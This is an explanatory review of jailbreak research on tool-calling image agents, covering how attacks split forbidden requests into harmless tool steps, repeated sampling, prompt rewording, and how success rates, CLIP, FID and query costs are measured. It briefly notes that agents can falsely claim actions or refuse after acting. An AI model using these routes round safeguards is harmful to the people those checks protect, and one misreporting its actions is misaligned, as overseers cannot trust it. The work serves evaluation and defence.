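# Jailbreak attacks on tool-using multimodal agents: measuring success, output quality and cost against standard defences

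## What is attacked, what counts as success, and where defences sit

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets an AI system to produce or do something its safeguards should prevent. These systems run on large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text and that developers then train to refuse harmful requests. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose review classifies 116 attacks and 63 defences, note that jailbreak research began with standalone models, where the model answers a prompt and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful.

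Many current systems can search the web, send messages, move files and build pictures in several steps, so a jailbreak can lead to an action or an image as well as text. Researchers mostly measure how often these attacks succeed, how good the results are and how many attempts they take, both with and without a defence.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model by itself only produces output for someone to read. To let it do more, a developer gives it a list of tools, which are pieces of software with a name and some inputs, such as a weather service or an image generator. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The developer's application sends the model the question and the list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which names the weather tool and gives Paris as the location. The application, not the model,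 runs the tool, gets back a temperature of 25 degrees and sends that to the model along with everything that came before. The model can then answer or make another call, and it can make as many calls as the task needs.

An agent uses a language model to plan steps and call tools to carry out a request. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's loop into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection, in which the agent reviews its own work. Simple agents skip some of these. One model may both plan and act, or a planner may hand the steps to separate executors. Either way, a model's text becomes input to another program, and that program's output goes back into the model. This gives an attacker more places to target than a single prompt and answer.

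### One picture, several tools

A tool-calling image agent makes a picture through several calls to generation and editing tools. *GenArtist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one. In a harmless example from the paper, the user wants a scene that includes a black bicycle, a blue scooter and a bird. The planner, a language model that also accepts images, splits the request into objects and background. It then chooses a base generator, in this case a tool that draws a scene from a layout of object positions. Users rarely supply a layout, so auxiliary tools fill in the missing positions.

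The planner next compares the picture with the request. The bicycle is missing and the scooter is the wrong colour. The planner calls an object-insertion tool to add the bicycle and checks the result, then calls an editing tool to turn the scooter blue and checks again. When an edit fails the check, the planner goes back and tries a different tool. The process stops when the picture passes or the planner reaches its step limit.

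This produces a tool-calling trace, the ordered record of the tools an agent called and the text it sent to each. Here, the agent would call the base generator with a description of the scene, then the insertion tool with "a black bicycle", and then the editing tool with the instruction about the scooter.

Later agents follow much the same pattern. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) treats image-making as a series of decisions with a fixed limit on generation and editing calls, and its planner can go back and edit an earlier version of the image. *CanvasAgent* (2026) adds tools that locate objects and cut them out, and acknowledges that stronger editing could also be used to make deceptive or harmful images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a similar design in a consumer image generator, whose "thinking mode" adds reasoning, tool use and live web search.

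### How acceptable steps make an unacceptable picture

The insertion tool in the bicycle example needs the name of an object and a position. A text filter attached to that tool would have only three words to check and no information about the picture's purpose. The planner has the whole request, but the request may have been worded mildly enough to get through. *OrchJail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on image agents, reports that the planner usually has its own safety training and individual tools may have their own safeguards, but typically no mechanism evaluates the sequence as a whole. Several steps that are harmless individually can therefore produce an image that breaks the rules.

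*GenArtist* has this problem too, even though it inspects the picture after every step. The inspection covers the objects, their colours, shapes and positions, the relations among them, the background, the style and the aesthetic quality, but not safety. If a forbidden request got past the planner, this loop would probably help the attacker, because it would keep repairing the picture until it matched the request.

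The complaint that nothing checks the whole applies more to research prototypes than to commercial products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists a policy check before a request reaches the image model, and a monitor that checks all text and images going into the image tool and then the final image before the user gets it. A check on the final image is well placed because it applies however the agent produced the image, though less so when the harm depends on what happens to the image afterwards.

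### Forbidden images, forbidden actions and planted instructions

*ToolSafe* (2026), which proposes a safety check on each tool call, includes a case of that kind. A user tells an agent to generate a picture of two invented politicians shaking hands, turn it into a video and post the video as genuine. The picture is unobjectionable by itself, but the harm lies in the deception, which reaches the public only when the agent posts the video.

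How success is measured depends on whether the user wants a forbidden image or a forbidden action. The judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded) can look at an image directly, but for an action it has to check what the tools did. The agent's reply isn't enough, because an agent can claim to have done something it didn't do, or write a refusal after it has already sent a forbidden message.

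In prompt injection, by contrast, someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent acts against its user or operator. The user may be innocent. In the handshake case, the guard model, a separate model that classifies content or tool calls as safe or unsafe, assessed harm separately from the source of the attack. It gave the action the maximum harm rating, recorded a malicious request from the user and found no sign of an attack by a third party.

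Studies often mix these situations, even though a defence can work against one and be useless against another. Mia and colleagues describe AttriGuard, which tests whether a proposed tool call follows from the user's goal or from untrusted text the agent has read. This is a sensible test for prompt injection, but it offers little protection against a jailbreak, because the harmful call does follow from the user's goal.

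The terms are not settled. Mia and colleagues distinguish how an attack enters from what the attacker wants, and they count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, so an injection that diverts the agent to another permitted task does not count. This rule is reasonable for a review, though it puts attacks by users and attacks by outsiders in one category. Reserving "jailbreak" for attacks by users has the advantage that a success rate then refers to one kind of attacker. Shahriar and colleagues found that most defensive work on agents concerns injection, and that the field covers text and code far more than images. Attacks in which a user seeks a forbidden image from an agent are therefore among the less studied.

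### What the attacker can observe

Most of the attacks in Shahriar and colleagues' survey succeed with black-box access, where the attacker sees only a system's inputs and visible outputs. Gray-box access adds partial knowledge, such as the developer's standing instructions or the tool specifications, and white-box access includes the model's weights or the gradients computed from them. Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore not much of a defence on its own.

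A chatbot's visible output is its answer, but it is less clear how much of an agent's work an attacker can see. Chen and colleagues call their setting black-box. They assume the attacker can see whether the agent refused, the final image and the trace, including the text sent to each tool, but not the safety rules or the model's internal calculations. Real products expose some of the trace. In OpenAI's image tool for developers, the main model rewrites the user's prompt before calling the image generator, and the developer can read the rewritten prompt in a field of the response.

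A trace reveals a good part of the tools' specification, and by Shahriar and colleagues' definitions an attacker who knows that specification already has gray-box access. A consumer app that returned only a picture would reveal much less. Mia and colleagues use "black-box" more broadly, to include an attacker who can also control outside content that the agent reads. Two results labelled "black-box" may therefore rest on quite different amounts of information and control.

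### Success, quality and cost

Scoring a jailbreak by whether the system refused can greatly overstate success when the output is an image. When OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images through its complete safety system, one of its two new image models produced a safe picture for 77.0% of them. The system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe image that the user would have seen. Counting every picture as a successful bypass would give a success rate of about 78%, but only about 1% of the prompts produced a harmful result.

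Refusal rates also vary by topic, with little relation to failure rates. The same system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and 9.2% of the political ones, yet the share of unsafe images was similar, at 0.52% and 0.35% respectively. The model mostly responded to political prompts by drawing something acceptable.

Chen and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the agent returns an image and the image matches the harmful request. Without the second condition, an automated search could succeed by making its prompts progressively milder. Output fidelity, meaning how closely the output matches the harmful request, is the main aspect of quality here. It cannot replace a success rate, because an attack that works on only two easy requests out of a hundred might still produce two images that match those requests closely.

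Success and output quality both need to be interpreted alongside cost, which is usually the number of requests sent to the target. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 0.5% chance of working. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. A paper could report either number as the success rate of the same attack on the same system. A low average cost can also mislead if the researchers calculate it only over the tasks where the attack succeeded.

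Testing an agent also requires deciding where to look for failure. Mia and colleagues ran an attack aimed at the planning stage on an agent whose final answers came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight text model. The share of unsafe plans rose from 26.00% to 91.49%. Judged by the final answer, though, the attack succeeded on only 11.54% of tasks, slightly below the 13.46% that the agent failed with no attack. The percentages fit a set of 52 tasks, so that difference is probably a single task. They conclude that final answers can hide serious compromise earlier in the process, and for planning this seems right. But an unsafe plan is not yet a harm, and the rate of unsafe tool interactions in the same experiment fell from 75.00% to 68.42%. The result is a good reason to record plans, tool calls and answers separately, but the 91.49% figure is not a good measure of how often the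 agent was jailbroken overall.

### Where the defences sit

Defences intervene at different points between the user's prompt and the finished result, and each point has its own weakness. The table lists these points in the order a request reaches them, and its account of the weaknesses draws on Mia and colleagues.

| Position | Defence | What it does | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | Model training | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests | Enforces no rules on tools or memory while the agent runs |
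| User's prompt | Input filter | Rejects prompts with suspicious wording or content | Misses harmful text that arrives later, from a tool or a web page |
| User's prompt | Random alteration | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | Multiplies the computing work, and may also refuse harmless requests |
| Between planner and tool | Guard model on tool calls | Classifies each call before it runs | Can miss harm that emerges only over several calls |
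| Finished result | Output classifier | Checks the answer or image before the user receives it | Cannot undo what the agent has already done |

The best place for a defence depends on what the attacker wants. If the goal is a picture, a classifier that checks the final output may still stop it after every earlier check has failed, but a check must come before the tool runs to stop a video from being posted or an email from being sent. Shahriar and colleagues found that most defences for agents act even earlier, before the model begins its work, when there is no plan or picture to examine.

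## How success, output quality and cost are calculated, and when figures can be compared

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals that a judge counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts. Researchers use ASRs to argue that one attack is stronger, or one system safer, than another. Using examples from well-cited jailbreak studies, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that ASRs often can't support such conclusions.

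They compare the problem to a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years, and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three. These figures are little help in judging which treatment is better, and adding patients won't change that.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn from some population. That probability depends on the success criterion, which defines what counts as a harmful response to a request. It also depends on the distribution of goals the tester cares about and on the attack conditions (how many tries the attacker gets, how the target is configured and what the attacker can see). In practice, a study substitutes a judge for the criterion and a finite list of prompts for the distribution.

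Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable when the probabilities they estimate are defined in the same way except for the factor being tested, and when each estimate is accurate. Using the same procedure for both doesn't guarantee either condition.

Papers use different criteria for success. *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating jailbreaks, counts a success only if the response shows an understanding of the malicious intent and answers it completely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts "partially successful" responses as successes. The gap Mia and colleagues found between unsafe plans and unsafe final answers also comes from applying two criteria to the same runs.

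### One try or several hundred

The number of tries is the condition that most often differs without the reader noticing. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1% and K at 392, the chance that every try fails is 0.99^392, or about 2%, so the attack succeeds about 98% of the time.

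The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight chat model. Their method leaves the prompt alone and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They took eight responses from each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. The established method optimised an addition to the prompt over 500 steps, but Huang and colleagues drew only one response from the result. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, 0.89 is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 is the chance that a single response does. The established method might still be weaker, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

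Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the experiment with 49 responses per prompt at each setting. The one-try success rate stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting, rising only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's wording is). But the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the success chance of many prompts but raised that of others from practically zero to slightly above it, and even a small chance per try adds up over many tries.

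This is also why an average ASR should not go into the formula. A one-try ASR of 20% is compatible with anything from 20% to almost 100% after 50 tries. It stays at 20% if a fifth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, and rises to almost 100% if every goal has a 20% chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by treating the success chance as unknown and giving it a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A Beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.8 also averages 20%, but it places most goals near 0 or 1 and gives an ASR of about 61% after 50 tries.

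Repeated tries can raise the success rate by themselves, so a new attack ought to beat plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this baseline with 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each prompt unaltered to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one response judged a success on 83% of the prompts. In the original comparison, the best method scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't directly comparable. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, and an attacker using a hosted product may be unable to set it.

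Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, also tested repeated attempts at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. None of their 50 harmful requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B on a single try. After 100 tries each, half had succeeded according to a judge that grades each answer for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness. With a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, the figure was 100%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on an extreme temperature, though its size depends heavily on the judge.

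The number of tries can also reverse a ranking. In the same study, an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request led a one-shot fictional framing by 32 percentage points on Vicuna, another open-weight model. The rephrasing attack could use up to 25 responses per goal, while the framing could use only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five, the rephrasing attack trailed by 50 points. They also cut the rephrasing attack from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

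A metric's label may not show how it was calculated. "Top-1" can mean the share of goals for which at least one of several attack prompts worked, or the success rate of the single best prompt across all goals. If two prompt templates each work on a different half of the goals, the first definition gives 100% and the second 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found both usages in prominent papers, and found that papers often left the definition unclear and the calculation out of the accompanying code.

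### Re-testing a single attack

Repeating an attack can also show how reliable it is. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times, word for word, for a total of 19,200 runs. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, served as the target and judged the results. Most attacks had a success rate near zero, and a smaller group worked much more often. Running each attack once would have estimated the average success rate but hidden how widely the rates varied. It would also have mislabelled weak attacks that happened to succeed and strong ones that happened to fail.

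They chose 384 with the standard formula for estimating a proportion,

n = z² · p(1 − p) / e²,

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, e is the margin of error, and p is set to 0.5 because that requires the largest sample. A margin of five percentage points needs 384 attacks. Turned around, the formula gives a margin of about 10 points for 100 goals and 14 points for 50, and jailbreak studies often use sets of about that size. Nguyen and colleagues, with 50 goals, make no claim that their differences are statistically significant. The same arithmetic applies to the 50 repeats of each attack. Freenor and colleagues report that the individual rates had settled by then, but an attack that works about half the time still has a margin of 14 points either way.

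A re-use success rate is the share of previously successful prompts that succeed again when the attacker resubmits them. Because it leaves out every prompt that failed the first time, it can be far higher than the ASR. If half of a set of prompts work 90% of the time and the other half work 10% of the time, the one-try ASR is 50%. But most first-try successes come from the reliable half, so 82% of them succeed again. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of goals for which the attacker gets a prompt that works a second time, which is 41% in this example.

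A tester may also require an attack to succeed on every try, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does. An attack that works on 70% of tries scores 99.8% if one success in five tries is enough, and 17% if all five must succeed. The lenient rule suits cases where an attacker needs only one harmful output and can keep asking. The strict rule better shows whether an attack is dependable, but it is a poor measure of safety because a system that fails to stop one attempt in five would look almost secure.

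### Test prompts that ask for nothing harmful

An accurate count of successes is still misleading if the goals aren't harmful. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, the unaltered prompts succeeded on a single try between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and in some categories the rate reached 80% to 94%. Rates this high mean that either the models were very unsafe or the prompts very mild.

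Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found many of the second kind. The adult-content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how subscription websites charge. They then checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that the prompts were meant to violate. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy. Seven were borderline, often because they asked only whether the model could do something, and two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported the highest ASR on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this political category, at over 0.80, despite OpenAI's ban.

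The criticism also applies to the resampling result, which used the same 160 prompts. Some of that 0.83 probably consists of ordinary answers to ordinary questions, so it overstates how often Llama 2 7B produces something dangerous when asked 50 times. This doesn't vindicate the published attacks, since they ran on these prompts too. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is more convincing evidence about repeated asking because none of their requests succeeded on the first try.

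Comparisons between topics have a related weakness, because test designers rarely have a way to make prompts equally difficult across topics. If a system fails on 60% of fraud prompts and 30% of violence prompts, the fraud prompts may have been harder for it to handle. The comparison would make sense if both sets were samples of what users really ask, because it would then describe how the system behaves in use.

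### What judge errors do to a success rate

Suppose that a share α of attacks truly succeeds. The judge recognises some fraction of these, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly passes some fraction of the failures, its false positive rate (FPR). The true successes contribute TPR · α to the reported rate, and the failures contribute FPR · (1 − α). The ASR a study should expect to report on one try per goal is therefore

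expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected ASRs are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. The numbers work out if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second:

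- 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

On the first system, the judge marks more successful attacks as failures than failed attacks as successes. On the second, the reverse is true. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts both kinds of error the same way.

Judges behave differently on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on a language model gave 64% and 36%, which made Haiku appear the more vulnerable of the two.

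Judges can differ greatly. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were small general-purpose models prompted to grade the responses. Gao reports precision, the share of flagged responses that were really harmful, and recall, another name for the TPR. These figures can be used to calculate the ASR that each judge would have given for the same responses.

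| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The last two rows would make a badly compromised set of responses look nearly harmless. Gao did not tune the grading instructions and used small models, so stronger judges may well do better, but high precision alone doesn't make a judge reliable. One evaluator in *JailMeter* had the opposite problem. It caught 98.63% of the real successes, but only 29.09% of the responses it flagged were successes, because it tended to count any answer with a compliant tone as a success.

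Gao suggests correcting the classifier's ASR by multiplying it by the classifier's precision. On these 596 responses that works well, bringing 53% down to 44%, next to a true figure of 45%. It is less safe as a general rule because precision falls when real successes are rare. Gao's figures imply an FPR of about 0.16 for the classifier. Against a well-defended system on which only 5% of attacks truly succeed, it would report about 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would still leave 17%. Solving the expected-ASR formula for α avoids this:

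α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This correction brings the 20% back to 5%, provided the two error rates were measured on responses like the ones under test. Measuring them requires human labels for each system and each attack, which is presumably why few studies do it. The correction also has to change when a goal is attempted more than once.

Repeated tries make at least one false positive more likely, because the judge can err on each try. A judge with an FPR of 1% will wrongly pass at least one of 100 independent failures 63% of the time. Such errors probably explain part of the gap between 50% and 100% in the resampling experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, where the responses included incoherent and unrelated answers.

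The effect of the judge also depends on the kind of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. Averaged over three models, these attacks scored 96.0% with the refusal-phrase judge, the highest of eight attacks, and 2.7% with the grading judge, the lowest. In 31 of 50 final responses, Vicuna only translated the request back into English, producing neither a refusal phrase nor a harmful answer. Which judge is stricter also varies by attack. The fictional framing scored zero with a trained classifier and 37.3% with the grading judge, while the translation attacks scored far higher with the classifier than with the grading judge.

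### CLIP similarity

For images, the judge is often a similarity score with a cut-off. CLIP is a model that learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to turn an image and a text into lists of numbers, or vectors, that point in similar directions when the two belong together. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between the text vector c and the image vector v:

cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (‖c‖ ‖v‖).

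In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) turned this into a measure of how well a caption fits a picture. A cosine can run from −1 to 1, but they saw values from about 0 to 0.4, so they set negative values to zero and multiplied the rest by 2.5 to spread the scores out. Some later papers rescale scores this way and others don't. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) notes that the same level of agreement appears as about 0.3 in some papers and about 0.75 in others. A cut-off of 0.3 is demanding on the raw scale but very lax on the rescaled one, where it corresponds to a cosine of 0.12.

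Hessel and colleagues validated the score on literal descriptions of photographs, where it agreed with human ratings better than earlier measures did. In one test directly relevant to jailbreaks, they changed a single noun in correct captions (for example "motorcycle" to "bicycle") and checked which version scored higher. The correct caption won 87.2% of the time. That is good for an automatic measure, but a forbidden picture can also differ from a permitted one by a single object, and an error rate of about one in eight is high when the score is used to determine whether an attack succeeded. Applying a fixed cut-off is also harder than choosing between two captions for the same picture. The score did worse on news captions, which require knowledge of the context, and the harm in an image often depends on context too.

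The CLIP similarity score also depends on which text is compared with the picture. An attacker usually rewords the harmful request until the system accepts it. If the tester compares the picture with the reworded prompt, a harmless picture can score well because it matches a harmless prompt. The formula in Chen and colleagues' study of image agents uses the candidate prompt, although the stated aim is a match with the original harmful request. Comparing the picture with the original request is safer, but even then a high score means only that the picture resembles the words. CLIP similarity does not measure whether the picture breaks a rule, would deceive anyone, or would be useful to the person who wanted it.

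### Fréchet Inception Distance

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images. A program passes every image through Inception, a network that learned to classify photographs, and records 2,048 numbers for each. It then calculates the mean of these numbers across each set, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how they vary together. The distance between the two sets is

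FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one number per image in place of 2,048, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Means of 5 and 2 with standard deviations of 2 and 1 would give 9 + 1 = 10. Lower is closer, and identical distributions give zero.

In jailbreak studies, FID compares the images an attack produced with reference images of what the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues, for example, made 500 reference images by giving the original harmful prompts to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, without its safety filter. A low FID in that case means that the attack's images resemble Stable Diffusion's. An agent with better tools might draw the requested scene more convincingly and still score worse because its style differs.

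With few images, FID comes out too high. Take two sets drawn from exactly the same source. Their true distance is zero, but their sample means will differ a little by chance, and since the formula squares the difference, chance can only add to the distance. The covariances add more. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the expected result from N generated images is approximately

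FID from N images ≈ true FID + C/N,

so halving the number of images doubles the excess. The constant C depends on the generator. Using the same N for every method is therefore not a cure, and in one of their tests, two networks with identical designs swapped places as N changed.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that the worst-case excess grows with d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of images. They cite an artificial example with 2,048 features in which estimates from 50,000 images consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order. Jailbreak studies typically have hundreds of images. Even 500 images are too few to determine a covariance matrix of that size, since 500 points can vary in at most 499 independent directions out of 2,048.

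Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to calculate FID at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite number of images. This works well with tens of thousands of images but much less well with a few hundred. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) used a variant of FID, and extrapolating from 150 images closed only 36% of the gap between the 150-image value and the full-sample value.

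If a study calculates FID only on images from successful jailbreaks, the attack with the higher ASR supplies more images, which in itself lowers its FID. A small FID lead for the more successful attack, such as 156.26 against 158.27 in one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons on image agents, is therefore weak evidence that its images are better. Some of the upward bias from having few images is common to both attacks and cancels out, but the remaining difference in bias could still be two points or more.

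Using more images would not fix every problem with FID. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), over 1,000 people judged the realism of images from 41 generators, and their judgements did not match the FID ranking. FID underrated diffusion models, the type behind most current image generators, whose pictures people found the most realistic. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) points to one likely cause. Inception learned its features from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and those features work less well on images unlike the ones in ImageNet, including human faces. This weakness is relevant to jailbreak tests because many forbidden pictures show people.

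FID also does not measure whether each picture matches the request it was meant to fulfil. If an attack produced all the right pictures but returned every one for the wrong request, its FID would not change. FID can support a claim that an attack's output broadly resembles a reference collection, but not that the images are harmful or would serve the attacker's purpose. For text and actions, the nearest equivalent is whether the jailbroken model still does the task competently, and researchers measure any loss of competence as a jailbreak tax.

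### Queries per success

To measure query cost, studies usually limit how many requests an attacker may send to the target for each goal (the query budget, B) and report the average number used in successful searches (q).

Including the failed searches takes a little arithmetic. Out of n goals, a share s succeeds. The successful searches use snq queries in total. If every failed search runs until the budget is gone, the failures use (1 − s)nB. Dividing the total by the number of successes, sn, gives

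queries per success = q + B(1 − s)/s.

*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), a platform for comparing optimisation programs, uses the general version, in which failed runs can stop at different points. This version divides the total number of queries across all runs by the number of successes.

Here are three invented attacks, each tried on 100 goals:

| Attack | Budget per goal | ASR | Average queries when successful | Queries per success |
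| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 80% | 40 | 40 + 25 = 65 |
| B | 20 | 50% | 8 | 8 + 20 = 28 |
| C | 20 | 10% | 4 | 4 + 180 = 184 |

Attack A has the highest ASR but costs more than twice as much per success as attack B. Someone who needs one particular picture would choose A, while someone who wants as many forbidden pictures as possible, and doesn't mind which, would choose B. Attack C is by far the most expensive, but it looks the cheapest if a paper reports only the cost of successful searches.

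The formula is simple bookkeeping, so it holds for any set of goals. But the result can be treated as the expected cost of achieving one chosen goal only if the goals are about equally hard and the attacker can start again with the same chance of success as before. If some goals are impossible, their true cost is infinite, which the average doesn't show. Hansen and colleagues also warn that when the tester imposes the budget and fewer than half the runs succeed, the figure is likely to be too high, because a longer run might have succeeded without restarting. They advise against drawing strong conclusions from a handful of successes, because 4 out of 15 is not significantly different from none.

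A curve showing the share of goals achieved within each number of queries avoids most of these problems. Readers can use it to compare A and B at any budget up to the limit, such as 20 queries. To draw the curve, a study has to log how many queries each successful search took, but most published tables give only the average.

A search normally stops when its own judge labels an attempt successful, so a false positive ends the search early. A lenient judge can therefore raise the ASR and lower the query count at the same time.

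Counting queries to the target also leaves out some of the computation an attack uses. Many attacks use helper models to write candidate prompts and decide which to send. In Chen and colleagues' method, a helper writes and scores three candidates at each step, and only the best one is sent to the image agent and counted. Nguyen and colleagues note that attacks with equal numbers of responses may use different amounts of computation. One attack they ran goes through 250 optimisation steps with 512 candidates each before sending the finished prompt to the target once, so it counts as one response, the same as a request typed by hand.

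Queries also differ in size. One request to an image agent can set off a dozen tool calls, each with its own price and waiting time, and a long prompt uses more tokens, the fragments of text by which providers usually charge. Two attacks with equal query counts can therefore differ greatly in price and running time. Refusals also matter if a commercial provider suspends accounts that send too many refused requests. An attack that needs 15 queries, 14 of them refused, might then lose an account for every success, whereas one that needs 30 and attracts no refusals could keep using the same account indefinitely.

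## Automated search experiments on image-making agents

In an automated search, a program keeps changing a forbidden request until the target carries it out or the query budget runs out. Researchers had run such searches against single image models since at least 2023. Chen and colleagues then ran one against tool-calling image agents and presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. They named their method OrchJail, after the "orchestration" of tools, which they describe as a critical and previously unexplored attack surface.

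The experiment tests five attacks on the same three agents with the same 100 requests, which is a good design for ranking the attacks. It provides much weaker evidence about how often the agents produce harmful pictures or whether tools make an image generator less safe.

### The agents and the requests

One target is GenArtist, which generates an image and then corrects it until it matches the request. The version that Wang and colleagues published uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, as its planner and open models such as Stable Diffusion XL as its tools.

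Another target, *CREA* (Venkatesh, Dunlop and Yanardag, 2025), divides the work among five roles, all played by GPT-4o. A director plans the picture, a prompt writer words the plan, an executor calls the image model, a critic grades the result and a strategist suggests changes. The critic gives up to five points for each of six aspects of creativity, none of which is safety. If a new picture scores below 26 out of 30, the agent revises it, up to three times. The last target, LayerCraft, reasons through a scene step by step and adds objects in layers.

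Chen and colleagues do not state which planner models they ran. GPT-4V and GPT-4o are both old by 2026 standards, and a newer planner could change every success rate in the experiment because the planner probably does much of the refusing in these agents.

The 100 requests come from *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (Deng and Chen, 2023), which has about 20 for each of five topics: violence, gore, crime, discrimination and sexual content. When Chen and colleagues sent the requests unmodified, none succeeded on any agent. This is a strength, given how often unaltered prompts succeeded in Chu and colleagues' comparison of text jailbreaks. But Chen and colleagues do not state how many times they sent each request, and a request that fails once can succeed when repeated. A search that can send dozens of queries should therefore have to beat the unmodified request sent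 the same number of times.

### Four attacks designed for single models

All four baselines come from work on individual image models. In *SneakyPrompt*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to change single words in a request, with the target's responses as feedback. They also reported one-time and re-use success separately, as Chen and colleagues do.

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a model can still draw things that its developers tried to remove from it. The method prepares prompts offline, without querying the target model. The researchers evaluated it on nudity and violence, so requests about crime and discrimination are outside its original use.

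DACA is Deng and Chen's own attack. A helper language model rewrites the request, again without querying the target.

JailFuzzer, introduced by Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024) in *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, is the method most similar to OrchJail. It adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs to find the ones that make it fail. One helper model rewrites the request, another picks the most promising version, and both can consult a memory of what worked before. OrchJail keeps most of this design and adds information about the agent's tools.

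Chen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving OrchJail, DACA and JailFuzzer the same helper, LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model from 2023. They write that they avoided stronger models because built-in safeguards stop those models from processing sensitive content. Yet *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes running DACA with GPT-5.4 as the helper. The choice of helper made a large difference in Deng and Chen's tests on DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image model, where DACA's prompts got through 46.8% of the time with the weakest of six helpers and 76.6% with the strongest. Attacks that rely on a helper might all do better with a current one, but not necessarily by the same amount.

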